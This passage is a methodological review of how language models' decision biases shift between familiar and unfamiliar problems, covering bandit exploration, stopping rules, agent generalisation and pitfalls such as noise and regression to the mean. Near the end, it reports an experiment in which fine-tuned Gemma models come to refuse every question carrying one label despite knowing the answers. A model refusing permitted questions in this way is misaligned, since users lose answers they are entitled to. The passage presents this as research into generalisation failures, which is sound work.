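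A longer horizon can also change the best decision. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.6, and an untried arm gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. With one pull left, the player should choose the known arm. With *n* pulls left, trying the new arm first gives an expected total reward of 0.5*n* + 0.5 × 0.6 × (*n* − 1), or 0.8*n* − 0.3, compared with 0.6*n* for staying with the known arm. Trying the new arm is better whenever at least two pulls remain. A greedy model that never tries it gets 9.7 less reward on average over 50 pulls and 59.7 less over 300, a loss about six times as large.

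To separate these effects, a tester can let the model play whole games, which gives its regret, and also show it histories written in advance and ask only for the next pull. In the second test, the model's earlier choices can't affect what it sees. If any pull of an arm other than the current leader counts as exploring, the tester can then calculate a signed bias for exploration. (The single-decision questions about the secretary problem work the same way.)

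### Training by imitation and by reinforcement

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandits with five arms and 50 pulls, and tested them for up to 300 pulls. The training problems came from one of two families. In the Gaussian family, rewards follow a bell curve and can be negative, while in the Bernoulli family each pull pays 1 or 0. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

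- *Supervised imitation* used about 32,000 decisions from UCB's own runs, with the calculation written out.
- *Reinforcement from rewards* used whatever the arms paid.
- *Reinforcement from regret* scored each choice from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best, which removed the luck.
- *Reinforcement for copying UCB* gave one point whenever the model chose the same arm as UCB, but did not show it the calculation.

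These are the results for the 7B model after training on Gaussian bandits, tested on 64 new ones from the same family. A run in the last column never pulled the best arm from pull 150 onwards:

| Player | Average reward over 300 pulls | Pulls of the best arm | Pulls of the current leader, first 50 | Runs that abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.79 | 63% | 49% | 0 |
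| Supervised imitation | 1.05 | 81% | 84% | 4 |
| Reinforcement from rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 78% | 3 |
| Reinforcement from regret | 1.01 | 81% | 84% | 4 |
| Reinforcement for copying UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 85% | 6 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 83% | 3 |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 90% | 16 |

All four kinds of training brought the model's rewards close to UCB's, and the improvement lasted for six times the training horizon. But an always-greedy player also earned 97% as much as UCB, even though it abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its runs. Average reward over 300 pulls is therefore a poor test of whether a model explores enough.

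The original 7B model never abandoned the best arm, but every trained version sometimes did. Chen and colleagues conclude that training made the models prone to giving up on it too soon. The counts are small, and the difference between six such runs and UCB's three could easily be chance. The spread of results is better evidence, because the trained models tended to pull the best arm either almost always or hardly ever, while the original model's share of pulls on it varied around a middling value.

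The model trained to copy UCB explained its choices with a slightly different formula, which appeared in 98% of its written reasoning:

score = *Q* + *C* × √(ln(*N* + 1) / *N*)

The bonus now depends only on how often the model has pulled that arm, so it doesn't grow while the model pulls other arms. Suppose *C* = 0.5, A always gives a reward of 0.85, and B gave 0.4 on its only pull. Real UCB would return to B on the 9th pull. Under the altered formula, B's score would stay at 0.82 and the model would never try B again, even if B's true average were 1.

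The altered formula predicted the model's choices better than UCB did, though not perfectly. The model made many arithmetic errors. In one printed example, it gave the bonus for an arm it had pulled twice as 0.55 instead of 0.74, apparently because it omitted the square root. When it departed from its own formula, it chose the current leader more than 86% of the time.

The reward for copying UCB did little to prevent this. UCB pulled the current leader 83% of the time in the first 50 pulls, so a student that always pulled the leader would match UCB's choice on most decisions. It would differ only when UCB explored, and exploration matters most on a long horizon.

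### What carried over to new rewards

The trained models mostly remained competitive when Chen and colleagues switched reward families or doubled the number of arms to ten. Two sets of tests with noisier rewards show why such results can mislead. In one set, the researchers spread out the arms' averages to match the added noise, so the best arm was about as easy to find as before, and the models did well. In the other, they kept the averages between 0 and 1, which made the best arm harder to find, and the models did badly. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the models' greedy bias.

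The models kept both their low average regret and their greedy bias on problems where a greedy player does well. A tester who used only these problems would have concluded that the models could handle noisy rewards.

After training on Bernoulli bandits, where rewards are never negative, the supervised model did badly on every Gaussian set. It made mistakes when adding negative numbers, and it often didn't choose the arm to which it had given the highest score. On one Gaussian set, this mismatch occurred 78% of the time. The rate rose to 89% when the researchers lowered the average reward by 1 and fell to 44% when they raised it by 1. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which arm is best or how much better it is, so the result suggests that negative numbers were the cause.

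Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning transfers more reliably than supervised imitation, but the reinforcement method that transferred best was also a form of imitation. Models that learned only from the arms' rewards or from regret were less reliable on the bandit family they weren't trained on. Training data also mattered, since the supervised model trained on Gaussian bandits followed UCB closely in both families.

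Among the 3B models, supervised imitation did best in almost every setting, again except when the rewards changed from Bernoulli to Gaussian. On familiar problems, it raised the share of pulls on the best arm from 33% to 81%, while reinforcement learning from rewards reached 49%.

The supervised 7B model also began to make more calculation errors at the 51st pull, just past the longest run in its training data. The example prompt in the paper lists each arm's pulls and average reward, but not the horizon. A model given only this information can't adjust its exploration to whether 10 or 260 pulls remain. UCB doesn't use the horizon either, so it is a fair comparison but not necessarily the best possible strategy.

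### Knowing the rule without following it

Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on exploration in a study of Google's Gemma 2 models. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2B model tried only 40% of the arms in a ten-armed bandit over 50 pulls. Reinforcement learning raised that share by 12 percentage points.

The two findings may be compatible because the models differed in how greedy they were before training. The original Qwen 7B chose the current leader in 49% of its first 50 pulls, and the original Qwen 3B in 86%. After training, all eight versions of these models were between 78% and 85%, close to UCB's 83%. Training made the 7B model greedier and the 3B model slightly less greedy, so the direction of the change seems to depend on how greedy a model already was.

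Schmied and colleagues also tested whether a lack of knowledge explains poor exploration. They asked Gemma 2 27B to write down the UCB rule, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if the right arm got the highest score.

The paper gives slightly different figures for this test in different places. The share of correct reasoning is 87% in the main text and 89% in an appendix. When the reasoning was correct, the model made the greedy choice 58% of the time according to the detailed results, or 64% according to the introduction. In the detailed results, it chose the arm with the highest score only 21% of the time. These differences don't change the conclusion that the model usually worked out what UCB would do but usually chose a different arm.

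UCB gives an untried arm an infinite score. The researchers called a choice greedy if it had the highest score among the arms *already tried* but not overall, so each greedy choice the model made passed over an untried arm. In one example, the model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It correctly gave the others infinite scores, noted that it would explore them later, and pressed green again.

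This "knowing-doing gap" is therefore mainly a failure to try new arms. When the researchers made the models try every arm once at the start, the 27B model almost matched UCB. The researchers expect larger models to behave similarly but did not test any.

They also used histories written in advance to detect another shortcut. They took short histories of random choices and repeated the last action up to 100 times. After many repetitions, the 2B model chose the repeated action 96% of the time even though another had paid more, while the 27B model did so 14% of the time. A tester who saw only whole games could easily have mistaken the 2B model's repetition for greed.

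### The names of the arms

Schmied and colleagues ran their bandits with coloured buttons and with numbered arms. In the ten-armed version, Gemma 2 27B tried about 65% of the buttons but almost 90% of the numbered arms. The descriptions of the game also differed a little, so this is only weak evidence that names matter.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested the effect of names directly. The game had three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so one pull of each was enough to find the best. The names were random strings, ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", words with good or bad associations, or descriptions that suggested a value, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". In the *helpful* version, the best arm had the most attractive name. In the *misleading* version, the names of the best and worst arms were swapped.

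These are the results when the models had to recommend clothes. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best arm, and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB, which ignores names, had a regret of 0.15.

| Model | Random strings | Ranks: helpful | Ranks: misleading | Descriptions: helpful | Descriptions: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
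| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

With random names, Qwen did about as well as UCB. With helpful ranks as names, it did much better because it went straight to the best arm. Qwen mostly failed to check the other arms after trying the one called "Highest", a sensible first choice, and this led to very high regret when the names were misleading. A tester who used only helpful names would have seen almost perfect scores from a model that was barely exploring. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but differences as large as Qwen's are unlikely to be due to chance.

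Gemini ignored the names in most other versions of the game. The clothing task required it to combine the descriptions with information about the user and the climate. Austin and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on names as tasks become more complex.

They also subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the arms gave −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the arms stayed the same, but models that weren't already trying every arm explored more. This may not be a mistake, because someone who expects rewards to average zero has good reason to look elsewhere after losing 25 and less reason after winning 75. A test for bias should state the range of possible rewards in the prompt.

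Even the letters X and Y can affect a model's choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to choose between Planet X and Planet Y without letting them reason. The models almost always began with X. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models tended to keep choosing the same one. At temperature zero, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90–97% of runs.

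This habit doesn't affect regret, since neither planet was better. In the unequal version, X paid off 75% of the time and Y 25%, so starting with X helped the models find the better planet. Swapping the letters in half of the runs would show how much of their success came from this luck.

### Learning when to stop

A related decision is when to stop gathering information and act. Suppose one of three boxes contains a prize, with chances of 68%, 28% and 4%, and each time you check a box, the prize falls to a fifth of its value. Guessing the most likely box immediately earns 68% of the prize's original value on average, while checking first can earn at most 20%.

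Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave Qwen3-8B games like this. With reasoning switched off, it responded to this example by checking the 4% box, then the 68% box, and guessing the one that was left. With reasoning on and the chances stated, it followed the researchers' benchmark strategy in 94% of games. (The benchmark is not always optimal. With three equally likely boxes and checks that cut the prize to 40%, it would check a box, which is worth 0.27, when an immediate guess is worth 0.33.)

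In a second task, the model had to read a data file of uncertain format. It could run small tests to identify the format, or run its code and see whether it worked. The penalty for running the code ranged from half to four times the penalty for a test. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model always tested first, whatever the penalties. Ding and colleagues then trained another version that was also given estimated probabilities for each format, and this version changed its behaviour as the penalties changed.

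The average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268, because testing first is a good habit when the relative cost of running code is high. The second version did significantly better at the two lowest relative costs, but not at the two highest. A test set with only high relative costs would not have distinguished the fixed habit of testing first from a rule that weighs the costs.

The test files were new, but the relative costs were the same four as in training, so this was an in-distribution test of how the model uses costs. The researchers did test worse probability estimates, and confidently wrong ones reduced the average reward from 0.269 to 0.203. A model can't fully correct for wrong estimates if it has no information showing that they are wrong, so this drop is weak evidence of a bad stopping rule.

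In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran an out-of-distribution test. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to read a conversation between a doctor and a patient and decide after each answer whether there was enough information for a diagnosis. A separate model asked the questions, and the conversations were complete before the test began, so deciding to continue did not affect the next question. This avoids the problem of diverging runs.

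Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to use conversation length as a shortcut. In three sample conversations, it became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, regardless of what the patient had said. The researchers instead trained the model on pairs of conversations that differed only in the last question and answer. The model should stop in the conversation where the new information made a correct diagnosis much more likely, and continue in the other. Both had the same number of turns, so the model couldn't use length to decide. The researchers also added written explanations for each decision.

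They tested the models on 100 familiar problems and 200 out-of-distribution dermatology problems. As a baseline, they calculated how often each model's diagnosis would have been right if it had always stopped after its average number of questions. Their method beat this baseline on both sets, though by less in dermatology. The original model and the one with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the baseline in dermatology, so their choices of when to stop were less useful than a fixed limit.

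These results show how well the models timed their decisions, but not whether they tended to stop too early or too late in dermatology.

### From controlled problems to whole environments

Larger environments are closer to the work that agents do, but it is harder to tell what rule an agent has learned in them. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement in five environments. They divided the tasks in each into easy and hard ones according to how well the original 7B model did. These are the 7B model's scores on hard tasks:

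| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 17 | 78 | 81 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 10 | 21 | 27 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 16 | 47 | 57 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 21 | 90 | 95 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 48 | 76 | 78 |

Training on easy tasks produced 64–94% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. Skills learned on easy tasks therefore carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment.

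They carried over much less well to other environments. Across both model sizes, training raised scores by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, but changed the average score in the other four by between −3 and +7 points. Large changes in opposite directions can partly cancel out in these averages. For example, training the 7B model on SearchQA raised its score by 18 points in WebShop and lowered it by 10 in AlfWorld, for an average gain of 6 across the four.

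These changes are hard to explain because the environments differ in many ways at once. They require different background knowledge, present information differently and accept different commands. For example, only BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step. The 7B model's WebShop score fell from 29 to 10 after training on BabyAI. The model might have learned a bad decision rule or come to depend on the list.

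An overall score also doesn't show the direction of error. Training the 3B model on easy BabyAI tasks cut its average number of turns from 10.8 to 4.2 and raised its score, so acting quickly evidently helped there. If the same model did badly at SearchQA, the score alone would not show whether it stopped searching too soon, searched for too long or misread what it found.

A tester could find out by pausing the search at chosen points and giving the original and trained models the same question and the same results so far. The results would contain the answer in half of the cases. Each model would then choose whether to answer or search again. Comparing their hit and false-alarm rates would show whether training had changed the response criterion for answering, the sensitivity or both.

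## Why a negative drift is hard to interpret

Suppose a model acts too often on familiar problems and, to a lesser degree, on unfamiliar ones, so that its bias drifts from +17.5 to +10 points. A model that had learned a general rule and applied it well to new problems should have little bias on the familiar problems too. Anyone who reads a negative drift as generalisation therefore has to explain why the model does worse on the problems it knows best.

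### How unfamiliar problems could bring out a better rule

One good explanation is that familiar wording triggers a shortcut, while unfamiliar wording leaves the model to work out the answer. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested this with well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour. The researchers then changed the 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle trivial, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. They also gave the easy versions new settings, such as football fans who switch teams when they meet. These are some of the scores on 64 puzzles:

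| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version, familiar wording | Easy version, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in the comparison did better on the easy puzzles once the wording no longer resembled the original. On a larger set of 97 easy puzzles in familiar wording, 38 of o1's answers contained material from the original puzzle or its solution. Clearer wording might explain part of the improvement, because language models wrote the new versions (the researchers checked them and edited some). Giving the original puzzles new settings as well would have shown how much the rewriting alone helped.

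Newer models make similar mistakes. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 riddles and 30 lookalikes without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the horse's name. In the lookalike, the cowboy leaves on Monday. The models answered 85% of the riddles and 51% of the lookalikes correctly, and gave half of the lookalikes a trick interpretation. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the lookalike. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same failure on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles.

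But unfamiliar content doesn't always remove a bias. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that were worth exactly the same, and said that people preferred one of them. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of either currency and a certain amount of one currency. Both models took the certain amount more often when it was in the currency that people preferred. They showed a bias even when the reported choices revealed no preference, such as people choosing 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas.

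The bias weakened as its consequences became more serious. If mistakes are also more serious on a tester's OOD set, a smaller bias there could be a response to the higher stakes rather than to the unfamiliar problem. Familiar wording can trigger bad answers, but a tester who finds a negative drift still needs to rule out several other explanations.

### The error grew, or the best decision moved

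The simplest rival explanation is that the bias grew in size. It may have started negative and become more negative, or started positive and ended further below zero than it had been above it. Reporting both biases, with an interval for the change in their size, is enough to detect either case.

Studies of human-like biases can miss an overshoot, in which a model moves against the usual human bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* points out that earlier work did not always distinguish this from a model merely failing to show the bias. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) addresses the problem by sorting answers into "rational", "human-like" and "other". If a model gives fewer human-like answers on unfamiliar problems, the tester can check whether it gives more rational ones or just makes different mistakes.

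Drift can also be negative because the best decision has moved towards what the model would have done anyway, which is harder to detect. An unchanged ordering rule produced a drift of −27 in the newsvendor problem this way, and a fixed escalation threshold produced a drift of −30.

The tester can check for this by moving the optimum in both directions. Suppose an assistant refers half of all applications whatever the costs, and the best rate on the ID set is 40%. If new costs raise the best rate to 50%, the assistant's bias falls from +10 points to zero. If they lower the best rate to 30%, its bias doubles to +20 points. A model that had learned to weigh the costs would have little bias in either case.

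### Noisier choices

A model can also become less biased by getting worse at telling cases apart. Take a model that acts too readily, and suppose that acting is the best decision in half of the cases in each set:

| Set | Hits | False alarms | Signed bias | Accuracy | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 95% | 40% | +17.5 points | 77.5% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| OOD | 70% | 50% | +10 points | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |

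Out of 100 ID cases, the model acts on 47.5 of the 50 that call for action and 20 of the 50 that don't, so it acts 67.5 times instead of 50. Out of 100 OOD cases, it acts on 35 of the 50 that call for action and 25 of the 50 that don't, or 60 in total. Misses have risen by 12.5 and false alarms by 5. The bias has fallen by 7.5 points only because most of the new mistakes are misses, which offset false alarms in the total.

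The model now makes 40 mistakes per 100 cases instead of 22.5, even though the drift of −7.5 points and the criterion's move closer to zero both look like improvements. It makes more misses and more false alarms, so its expected loss is higher however we weight the two.

Random guessing reduces bias in a balanced set like this one. If the model had replaced 43% of its ID decisions with coin flips, its bias would have fallen by 43%, to +10 points, and its accuracy to 66%. If it had flipped a coin for every decision, it would have had no bias. In an unbalanced set, random guessing can add bias. If only 20% of cases call for action, a model that flips a coin every time has a bias of +30 points.

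Some models pass through both kinds of low bias as they learn. *CxMP* (2026) tests whether models understand sentences such as "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", where Gianna provided the receipt. The results suggest that models first answer at random, without bias, then develop shallow heuristics such as choosing the nearest noun, and finally become more accurate.

Researchers can test for noise by measuring sensitivity and regret as well as bias. A model that has only become more cautious should keep most of its sensitivity, as the models in Laubrock's experiment did when the stated share of AI-written texts changed. A drop in sensitivity of about 1.4, as in the table, is far too large to be a side effect of caution.

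Pairs of problems with opposite answers help to identify what has gone wrong. Dong and colleagues show a model the same tool in two situations, one where it helps and one where it does harm. A model that ignores the situation leans equally towards "yes" in both. A model that considers the situation but is too ready to act may also say "yes" both times, but it leans more strongly towards "yes" where the tool helps. At the loan desk, a tester could change one decisive fact about an applicant and see whether the assistant becomes more inclined to refer.

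A negative drift can also be hard to interpret because unfamiliar problems may produce more answers that the scoring program can't read. In one experiment on whether models can detect interference with their own internal activity, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) got a *d*′ of 0.004 when it excluded unreadable answers and −0.12 when it counted them as showing no detection. Neither figure was evidence about the models, because the difference came from unequal rates of unreadable answers. Testers shouldn't interpret a drift if its sign depends on how they handle these answers.

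### Easier problems

The OOD problems may just be easier. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, which come from fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to imitate optimal policies in synthetic tasks. In their simplest task, a system has an energy level from 0 to 9, and the model must choose in each period whether to charge or work. Working earns more at higher levels but tends to use up energy. The task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), meaning the current state contains everything the model needs to know about the past.

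In the training tasks, each action changed the energy level with a probability between 0.5 and 1. In the OOD tasks, the probability was between 0.3 and 0.5. The researchers measured the *optimality gap*, the share of the best achievable reward that the model failed to earn:

| Number of periods | Gap on ID tasks | Gap on OOD tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 15% | 6% |
| 15 | 15% | 7% |

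The fine-tuned model did better on the unfamiliar tasks at every length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these tasks may be easier because the energy level changes less often.

A small calculation shows one way in which this could happen. Suppose the energy level is 1 and two periods remain. Leaving aside any discounting of future rewards, working twice earns (2 − *p*)/9 on average, where *p* is the probability of a change. Charging first and then working earns (1 + *p*)/9 − 0.02, because charging costs 0.02. Working is therefore better when *p* is below 0.59. In the OOD tasks, "work" is always the right answer in this situation, while in the training tasks it depends on *p*. (With three periods left, the switch comes at about 0.34, so not every decision becomes this easy.)

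Results on the other two tasks give this explanation some support. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the model sees only a noisy reading of the energy level. The researchers trained it on readings that were right 80% of the time and tested it on readings that were right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time. The gap stayed at around 10% throughout. An *ambiguous* POMDP (APOMDP) adds uncertainty about how the system works. The researchers trained the model to be midway between optimism and pessimism about this, then tested it at both extremes. The gap was only slightly larger than on the ID tasks. Performance held up well in both cases, but it improved only where there was a separate reason to think the new tasks were easier.

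A tester can check by running other decision-makers on both sets. On the ID tasks, a random policy lost 46–58% of the best achievable reward, and the original model lost 16–43%. If these losses also fell sharply on the OOD tasks, fine-tuning would deserve little credit for the smaller gap. (The gap also has no direction, so these results can't show whether the model charged too often or worked too often.)

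Another approach is to compare problems of the same difficulty. Suppose that in both the ID and OOD sets, an assistant has a bias of +20 points on borderline applicants and +2 on clear-cut ones. If half of the ID cases and a tenth of the OOD cases are borderline, its average bias is +11 points on the ID set and +3.8 on the OOD set. The drift is −7.2 points, although the assistant treats each kind of applicant the same way in both sets. Reweighting the OOD set so that half of its cases are borderline would remove the drift.

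Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, extend this idea to problems with many features. One of their examples is a model that predicts employment, with an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. They divide such a change into three parts:

- a different mix of examples that are common in both places
- a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment
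- errors on people who are rare or absent in the training data

To separate these, they train a classifier to predict which state a person comes from, and give the most weight to people whose state it can't predict. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the densities of a type of person in the two states, the weight is proportional to *p*(*x*)*q*(*x*)/[*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)]. A tester can use the signed error in place of their measure of loss, because the method only adds and subtracts averages.

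Reweighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the usual adjustments deal only with the observable part of a shift. They calculate bounds on worst-case performance under different assumptions about the unobserved part.

Difficulty is also hard to measure. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates it from which problems many models get right or wrong, but warns that the estimates could change as models improve. A tester could instead make the OOD problems harder, as *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) does in its tests of deductive reasoning. A smaller bias on the OOD problems then couldn't be due to their being easier, but noise would be a more likely explanation.

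### No room to move, and errors that cancel

Limits on the possible answers can shrink a bias too. A model that always acts has a bias of +50 points if acting is right in half of the cases, but only +5 if acting is right in 95% of them, because there are few cases in which it can act wrongly. The drift from the first set of cases to the second is −45 points, even though the model behaves the same way in both. Order sizes have similar limits. If demand never exceeds 300 and the best order is 290, a vendor who never orders more than the maximum demand can order at most 10 too many.

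Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found that this was a serious problem in SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs software agents with and without folders of written instructions called skills. In 58% of the 1,421 combinations of agent and task they compared, the agent scored zero in every run without the skill, so the skill couldn't lower the score. In another 18%, the agent already had a perfect score, so the skill couldn't raise it. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) makes the same point about items near the floor or ceiling, whose scores can move in only one direction.

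The tester can compare hit and false-alarm rates, which both stay at 100% for the model that always acts. When the decision is a quantity, the tester can count how many answers are at a limit. Choosing OOD problems that leave plenty of room for errors in both directions is better still.

Errors can also cancel on the OOD set, as the credit-score rule's errors did for newcomers and people who had just lost their jobs. An assistant might have a bias of +10 points for both groups on the ID set, but +30 for one and −30 for the other on an evenly split OOD set. The OOD bias is then zero and the drift is −10 points, although the bias within each group has tripled in size.

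Estimating the bias separately for each of the two groups would reveal this. With enough groups, though, some will seem to have a large bias by chance. *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (2025) describes a method that searches for groups in which performance has changed. An expert first has to specify the smallest group and the smallest change that would matter in practice, so that the search ignores anything smaller.

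### Choosing the familiar problems because the bias was large

Testers often want to study a bias where it is strongest, so they try several types of problem and keep the one with the most extreme result. Some of that result is usually luck that won't recur, so the measured bias will tend to be smaller on the next set of problems, whether or not they are familiar, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

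Suppose a tester tries 20 types of loan application. The true biases average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. Noise then accounts for half of the variance in the results:

5² / (5² + 5²) = 0.5.

If the highest measured bias is +14 points, the best estimate of the true bias for that type is therefore +7 points. A fresh sample of the *same* applications would show a drift of −7 points on average.

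In a real example, again from SkillsBench, one strategy uses an agent's score without a skill to decide whether to load the skill. When Zhang and Long replayed this strategy on past runs, it seemed to improve results by 2–3 points. They then shuffled the labels that recorded which runs had used a skill, which removed any real effect of skills, but the strategy still seemed to gain 4–7 points. This happened because, when an agent had been lucky without the skill, the strategy left the skill out and kept the lucky score. The strategy did not significantly improve results on held-out runs, which had played no part in the decision.

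The results for individual tasks were also unstable. Skills appeared to do harm on 13 tasks that were in both of the researchers' batches of data, but on eight of these, the effect was positive in one batch and negative in the other.

The tester can avoid this trap by using one sample to choose the problems and a fresh one to measure the ID bias. Choosing problems without looking at any model's answers is even safer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) did this for one of its test sets, using a formula to select the problems and fixing the set before running any model. For another set, it kept types of problem that Claude Sonnet 5 often got wrong, then generated new examples of them. As the paper acknowledges, the new examples still come from types selected for that model's errors, so the results hold only for those types.

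An unselected comparison set can show how much the selection matters, but the items left out of a benchmark can be a selected set too. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar benchmark in 30 languages, mainly used sentences that at least two of five models got wrong. It compared them with 541 sentences from outside the benchmark, but at most one model had got each of these wrong, so they were probably easier than average. A random sample of all the candidate sentences would have been a better comparison.

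### A different policy for unfamiliar problems

A model may also have several policies and use features of the problem to choose between them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on a mixture of two policies for responding to easy science questions, each of which could be labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The policy called Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. Each response begins with the policy's name, so the researchers could see which policy the model was using.

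After this training, the model used each policy about half the time. The researchers then trained it further with rewards for correct answers, but only on questions labelled A:

| Questions | Accuracy before reward training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 40% | 63% |
| Labelled B | 40% | 0% |

The questions were identical apart from the label, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. The model still knew the answers, but it now used the Alice policy every time and refused everything labelled B. If answering counts as the action, its bias was about zero on A and −100 points on B. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the much larger Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on A and fell from 44% to 0% on B.

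A simple version of the mathematics explains why. Suppose the model uses policy *i* with probability *w*<sub>i</sub>, and that policy earns an average reward of *r*<sub>i</sub> on the training questions. The probabilities depend on adjustable scores, and training changes the score of policy *i* at a rate of

*w*<sub>i</sub> × (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *R*),

where *R* is the average reward over all the policies. If Alice earns 0.6 on questions labelled A, Bob earns nothing and the model uses each half the time, *R* is 0.3. Alice's score then rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. What either policy does on questions labelled B doesn't enter the formula. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in this idealised setting, the probability of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward goes to zero.

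The effect does not depend on explicit labels. In another experiment, one policy answered science questions and the other answered questions about reading passages. Rewarding Gemma 3 4B only on the reading questions raised its accuracy on them from 17% to 34%, but lowered its accuracy on the science questions from 37% to 0%.

These models failed because the researchers had taught them policies that could fail in this way. The experiments show that good results in training can coexist with complete failure elsewhere, but not how often this happens in ordinary models. The researchers call the setup artificial.

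A model that switches policies can also look less biased. A bank's assistant might refer too many applicants when they use the standard form, but switch to referring everyone who writes a long personal statement when they use a new one. If the number of long statements matched the number of risky applicants, the assistant would show no bias on the new form, even though it was referring the wrong people.

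The tester can detect a switch in policy by giving the model identical problems with different labels, forms or wording. If the decisions change, the presentation is affecting the policy. But the tempting explanation for a negative drift is that the model switches from a shortcut to a calculation on unfamiliar problems, and detecting a switch isn't enough to confirm this. The tester also has to check that the policy used on unfamiliar problems is a good one, by varying the costs and other decisive facts while keeping the unfamiliar wording fixed.

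### What would justify calling it generalisation

A *graded series* of OOD sets, at increasing distances from the reference distribution, can help separate these explanations. For example, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) sorted problems by how far their meaning was from a familiar core and drew five test sets of 80 problems each. For decision problems, changing a problem generator's settings in steps is often more useful, because the tester can calculate how the best decision should change at each step.

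The table shows what each explanation typically predicts when a positive bias shrinks. The second row covers a bias that was negative from the start.

| Explanation | Regret on the OOD set | Sensitivity | Bias across a graded series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar problems bring out a general rule | Lower | Same or higher | Stays small, whichever way the best decision moves |
| The bias was already negative | Usually higher | Can stay the same | Becomes more negative |
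| The best decision moved towards the model's default | Lower at first, then higher | Can stay the same | Passes through zero and changes sign |
| Choices became noisier | Higher | Lower | Approaches the bias of random guessing |
| The problems were easier | Lower, for other models too | Higher, for other models too | Follows difficulty instead of distance |
| The scale left no room | Often lower, because fewer errors are possible | Same | Returns when there is room again |
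| Opposite errors cancelled | Higher | Usually lower overall | Small on average, but large within groups |
| The tester chose an extreme ID set | Often lower, even on fresh ID problems | No particular change | Drops on the first fresh sample, then stays level |
| The model switched to a different policy | Higher or lower | Higher or lower | Jumps when the triggering feature appears |

Several of these can happen at once, so a result that fits one row does not rule out the others. Good performance on one OOD set is also weak evidence that a model generalises. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared models' performance on different OOD sets after allowing for their in-distribution performance, and found that models that did better on one set sometimes did better on another and sometimes did worse. The same shortcut may also work on both the training data and the OOD set, which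 *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found to be common in question answering.

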